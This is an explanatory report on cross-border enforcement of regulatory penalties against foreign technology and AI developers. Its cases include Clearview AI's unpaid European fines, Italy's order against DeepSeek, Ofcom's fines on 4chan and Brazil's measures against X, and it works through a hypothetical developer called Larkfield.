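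Treaties rarely help regulators collect fines abroad. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 covers civil and commercial cases but excludes administrative matters. Treaties on criminal assistance help prosecutors gather evidence, but many regulatory fines aren't criminal penalties. Agreements between regulators usually let them share information but not collect each other's fines. But Australia and New Zealand have each enforced some of the other's regulatory fines since 2013. Governments that trust each other's laws can make this kind of agreement, so a group of countries with the same AI rules could try it. It would help them little if the developer's money were in a country outside the group.

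### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported an early challenge to the company in May 2021. European data protection authorities then imposed these fines:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
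| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million. Clearview has not paid them, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, cited in TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. Noyb is campaigning against Clearview, but the company itself has said that the Dutch fine is unenforceable. The British fine is still under appeal.

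The second French fine resembles Larkfield's daily fine. France's regulator had ordered Clearview to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it held, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. A growing fine puts no pressure on a company that doesn't expect to pay it. In a press release after a British tribunal ruled in its favour in 2023, Clearview said it had more than 30 billion images. TRT World gives Clearview's later figure as more than 60 billion, so the database roughly doubled while the fines went unpaid.

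Fines can also go unpaid when a company has assets in the regulator's country. Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, yet Ireland's data protection regulator has collected barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion it has imposed on companies, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it is payable, and appeals take years. If Ireland wins, it can eventually seize property in Dublin, whereas France has no Clearview assets to seize.

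American courts have had more success with Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in its photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million. That implies a total value of about $225 million, roughly twice the EU fines, so Clearview may have been unable to pay them even if it had wanted to.

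### The British rulings

Clearview did not formally contest the Dutch decision, but it has fought the British one for more than four years. The dispute has so far been about whether the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, had the power to fine the company.

In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. It found that the company's activities were within the law's territorial scope but outside the law because of their subject matter, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government bodies.

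The Upper Tribunal reversed this two years later. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the regulator won on three of its four grounds. The tribunal held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that a private company doesn't escape the law by selling to foreign governments. It did not decide whether the £7.5 million fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out, but sent that question back to the lower tribunal.

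Clearview got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, the company argued that the law covers only those who monitor behaviour themselves, and that it only supplies a search tool. The ICO replied that collecting and organizing the photographs is itself monitoring, and quoted Clearview's marketing about "behavioral trends". Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argued that only governments can claim government immunity. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

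If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the fine is justified, and the ICO must then try to collect it in the United States, where courts will probably refuse to enforce it. The ruling will matter more to companies with customers or property in Britain, which would have to take a broad reading of the law seriously.

The ICO also ordered Clearview to delete British residents' data. The company says this would put it out of business, presumably because it can't tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain. The claim helps Clearview's case, so it deserves some scepticism, but if true, it would explain why the company is working so hard to fight a fairly small fine.

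British Columbia's Court of Appeal took a similar view of jurisdiction in February 2026, when it upheld the provincial privacy commissioner's decision against Clearview. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026) notes that the province's law can apply to a company that systematically collects residents' data, even after the company stops doing business there. A developer that leaves a market could therefore keep some of its duties, but the authorities would have lost the easiest way to enforce them.

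### Reaching the executives

Because the fines had so little effect, regulators and campaigners turned their attention to Clearview's managers. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, it said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations can lead to prison.

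Neither attempt is known to have led to a charge or payment. Austria would struggle to extradite an American manager, since extradition treaties normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A warrant could still make travel to Europe risky. Binance's founder flew to the United States to plead guilty, but he had an exchange to protect there, and Clearview's managers have no comparable reason to go to Vienna.

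Clearview is a harder case for regulators than a frontier developer would usually be. It says it has no customers in the EU, so regulators there can't threaten its sales.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's service instead of starting with a fine. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

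The restriction was incomplete because people who already had the app could reportedly keep using it, and anyone could run DeepSeek's published models on computers other than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition and consumer authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over whether the chatbot warned people clearly enough that its answers might be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. It is unclear whether the data protection authority has lifted its order.

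The South Korean case is a clearer example of a penalty that ended once the company complied. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's recommendation, revised its privacy policy, and resumed downloads about ten weeks later. But better warnings and a new privacy policy are inexpensive, so neither case shows that DeepSeek would accept an expensive safety duty rather than lose its users in one country.

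### 4chan takes the dispute to America

4chan, an American message board, has refused to pay fines from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. The Online Safety Act required 4chan to assess the risk of illegal content on its site, and Ofcom asked to see the assessment. When 4chan did not provide it, Ofcom fined the company £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines of £520,000, mostly because 4chan had no age checks to keep children away from pornography.

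4chan and another site, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They argued that its demands violated their constitutional right to free speech and had no legal force in the United States. Ofcom replied that it was immune from the suit as part of a foreign state. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled on this.

4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom may change little, because Ofcom can't collect its fines in America even if it wins on immunity, and a ruling for 4chan would mostly confirm that. In a similar earlier case, Yahoo sued in California after a French court threatened it with daily fines over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without deciding whether American courts could enforce the French orders.

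Ofcom has stronger powers at home. It can ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. It does not appear to have sought such an order against 4chan. A block would anger some users, and others could bypass it by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Cutting off payments might work better against an AI developer, which has paying customers.

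### Blocking laws and shield bills

A blocking law forbids companies to comply with certain foreign rules. Since 1996 the EU has prohibited European companies from complying with specified American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Many of them still left Iran when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. Total, the French oil company, left because it depended on American banks and investors.

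Blocking laws can work better at keeping evidence from foreign regulators. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. If country B had such a law, Larkfield could truthfully say that handing over the logs was illegal, but country C might not accept the excuse. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French blocking law did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce evidence.

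Shield laws protect companies from foreign judgments. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts can't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless it meets American standards for free speech. Wyoming legislators proposed going further with the GRANITE Act, which would let Americans sue foreign governments that penalize their speech. A federal law already determines when foreign states are immune from lawsuits, so a state law may achieve little.

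In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also warned large American technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or restricted their speech to satisfy European or British rules. If AI developers received a similar warning, Larkfield could be penalized in A for doing what C requires.

### American threats over European rules

In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that impose digital taxes or fines on American companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. This is the clearest case of such a threat changing a policy, although the policy was a tax rather than a safety rule.

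The EU has mostly continued to impose penalties:

- **September 2025.** The Commission reportedly delayed a fine on Google by a few days after its trade commissioner objected, then imposed it anyway, at €2.95 billion. Trump threatened a trade investigation.
- **December 2025.** The Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the country. It later said it would join Elon Musk's legal challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.
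- **June 2026.** The Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while its investigation continued, as Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) reports.
- **July 2026.** Trump threatened tariffs and investigations after the Commission fined Google €890 million. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed a Financial Times interview in which the Commission's top competition official, Anthony Whelan, denied that political pressure was stopping cases.

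Whelan would probably say this whether or not it were true, but the record mostly supports him. Only one delay can be confidently traced to a trade dispute, and it lasted a few days. Pressure could also lead officials to choose smaller fines or not open a case, which would be hard to see from outside. The Commission has not yet fined a model developer under the AI Act, so Washington's reaction to such a fine is unknown.

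### How many countries can act across borders

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, provides the best available count of countries with cross-border enforcement arrangements for AI. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, one of which combines mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries have "relatively stable" arrangements on this indicator. The other percentages in the same group imply seven countries.

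Since January 2024, a qualifying country must have both cooperated with another country on an AI investigation or enforcement action and issued a ruling or decision about a foreign AI provider. It must also have either a way to handle cross-border complaints or rules on market access for foreign AI services. A country that has only cooperated or only issued a ruling or decision gets a lower grade.

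This is a low standard for enforcement. Sharing information with another regulator can meet the first requirement, and an unpaid fine can meet the second. A decision like the Dutch fine on Clearview would count, even though the Netherlands seems to have collected nothing. The index doesn't measure whether the foreign company paid, changed its conduct or even replied.

The index could also miss real arrangements, because regulators often cooperate in confidence and the researchers used only public documents, recording "no" when they found none. The 24 countries are not a representative sample, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other companies that foreign regulators might investigate. However, the criteria are published in detail, so other researchers can check them. On this evidence, most of the countries lack even a basic record of cross-border cooperation and decisions,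 and it is unclear how many of the seven could collect a fine.

### Penalties that work without the home state

Brazil enforced penalties against a foreign company without another government's help. In August 2024 X refused to obey court orders to block certain user accounts and closed its Brazilian office. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had internet providers block X nationwide. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and Starlink, which Elon Musk also controls, and took about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) from them to pay X's fines. X then blocked the user accounts, appointed a local representative and paid the rest of the fines. Brazilians regained access on 8 October, after more than five weeks.

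The method worked, but it had serious drawbacks for Brazil. More than 20 million people lost a service they used, and Moraes threatened to fine anyone who reached X through a VPN. Taking Starlink's money was hard to justify, since Starlink had different shareholders from X, which had incurred the fines. In July 2025 the United States announced steep tariffs on Brazilian goods and imposed sanctions on Moraes. Its main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but it also cited Brazilian orders against American platforms.

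| Penalty | What the state needs | Main cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Market restriction | App stores, internet providers or customers it can give orders to | Its own people lose the service |
| Seizure of local assets | Bank balances, property or unpaid invoices within its borders | Foreign companies may keep less money there |
| Duties on local partners | Local businesses or agencies that deal with the developer | Partners pay for a fault that may not be theirs |

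Suppose Larkfield refuses to pay C's daily fine of $200,000. It has $2 million in a bank in C, and customers there owe it another $3 million, which a court can order them to pay to the regulator instead. C can therefore collect $5 million, which covers 25 days of fines. After that, the debt keeps growing, but C can't collect any more of it.

C can still ban sales. If Larkfield makes a profit of $20 million a year in C, a complete ban costs it about $55,000 a day. But if its customers would lose $40 million a year by switching to the next best model, the ban costs them about $110,000 a day. A ban on new models alone, which was the original penalty, is easier for C to maintain because hospitals can keep using the ones they have, but it puts less pressure on Larkfield at first. C can reduce the cost of a full ban by ensuring its hospitals have an alternative. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner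 Newsletter* (2026) describes European efforts to depend less on American technology companies, which could have this effect.

Duties on partners are the easiest to enforce, because the partner is local. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview unlawfully. It could collect from the police even though it could not compel Clearview to pay. Berlin's data protection commissioner took a similar approach in June 2025 by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The companies had to consider the report but did not have to remove the app. An order to a partner will usually achieve more than a request, but the state should give the partner time to find another supplier.

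C could avoid some of these costs by requiring a deposit before a developer enters the market. The EU's AI Act requires a local representative but no deposit. If Larkfield had deposited $5 million, C could collect the first 25 days of fines even if the company had emptied its bank account. A larger deposit would cover a longer dispute, but $20 million would tie up as much as Larkfield earns in C in a year, and a smaller developer might decide not to sell there.
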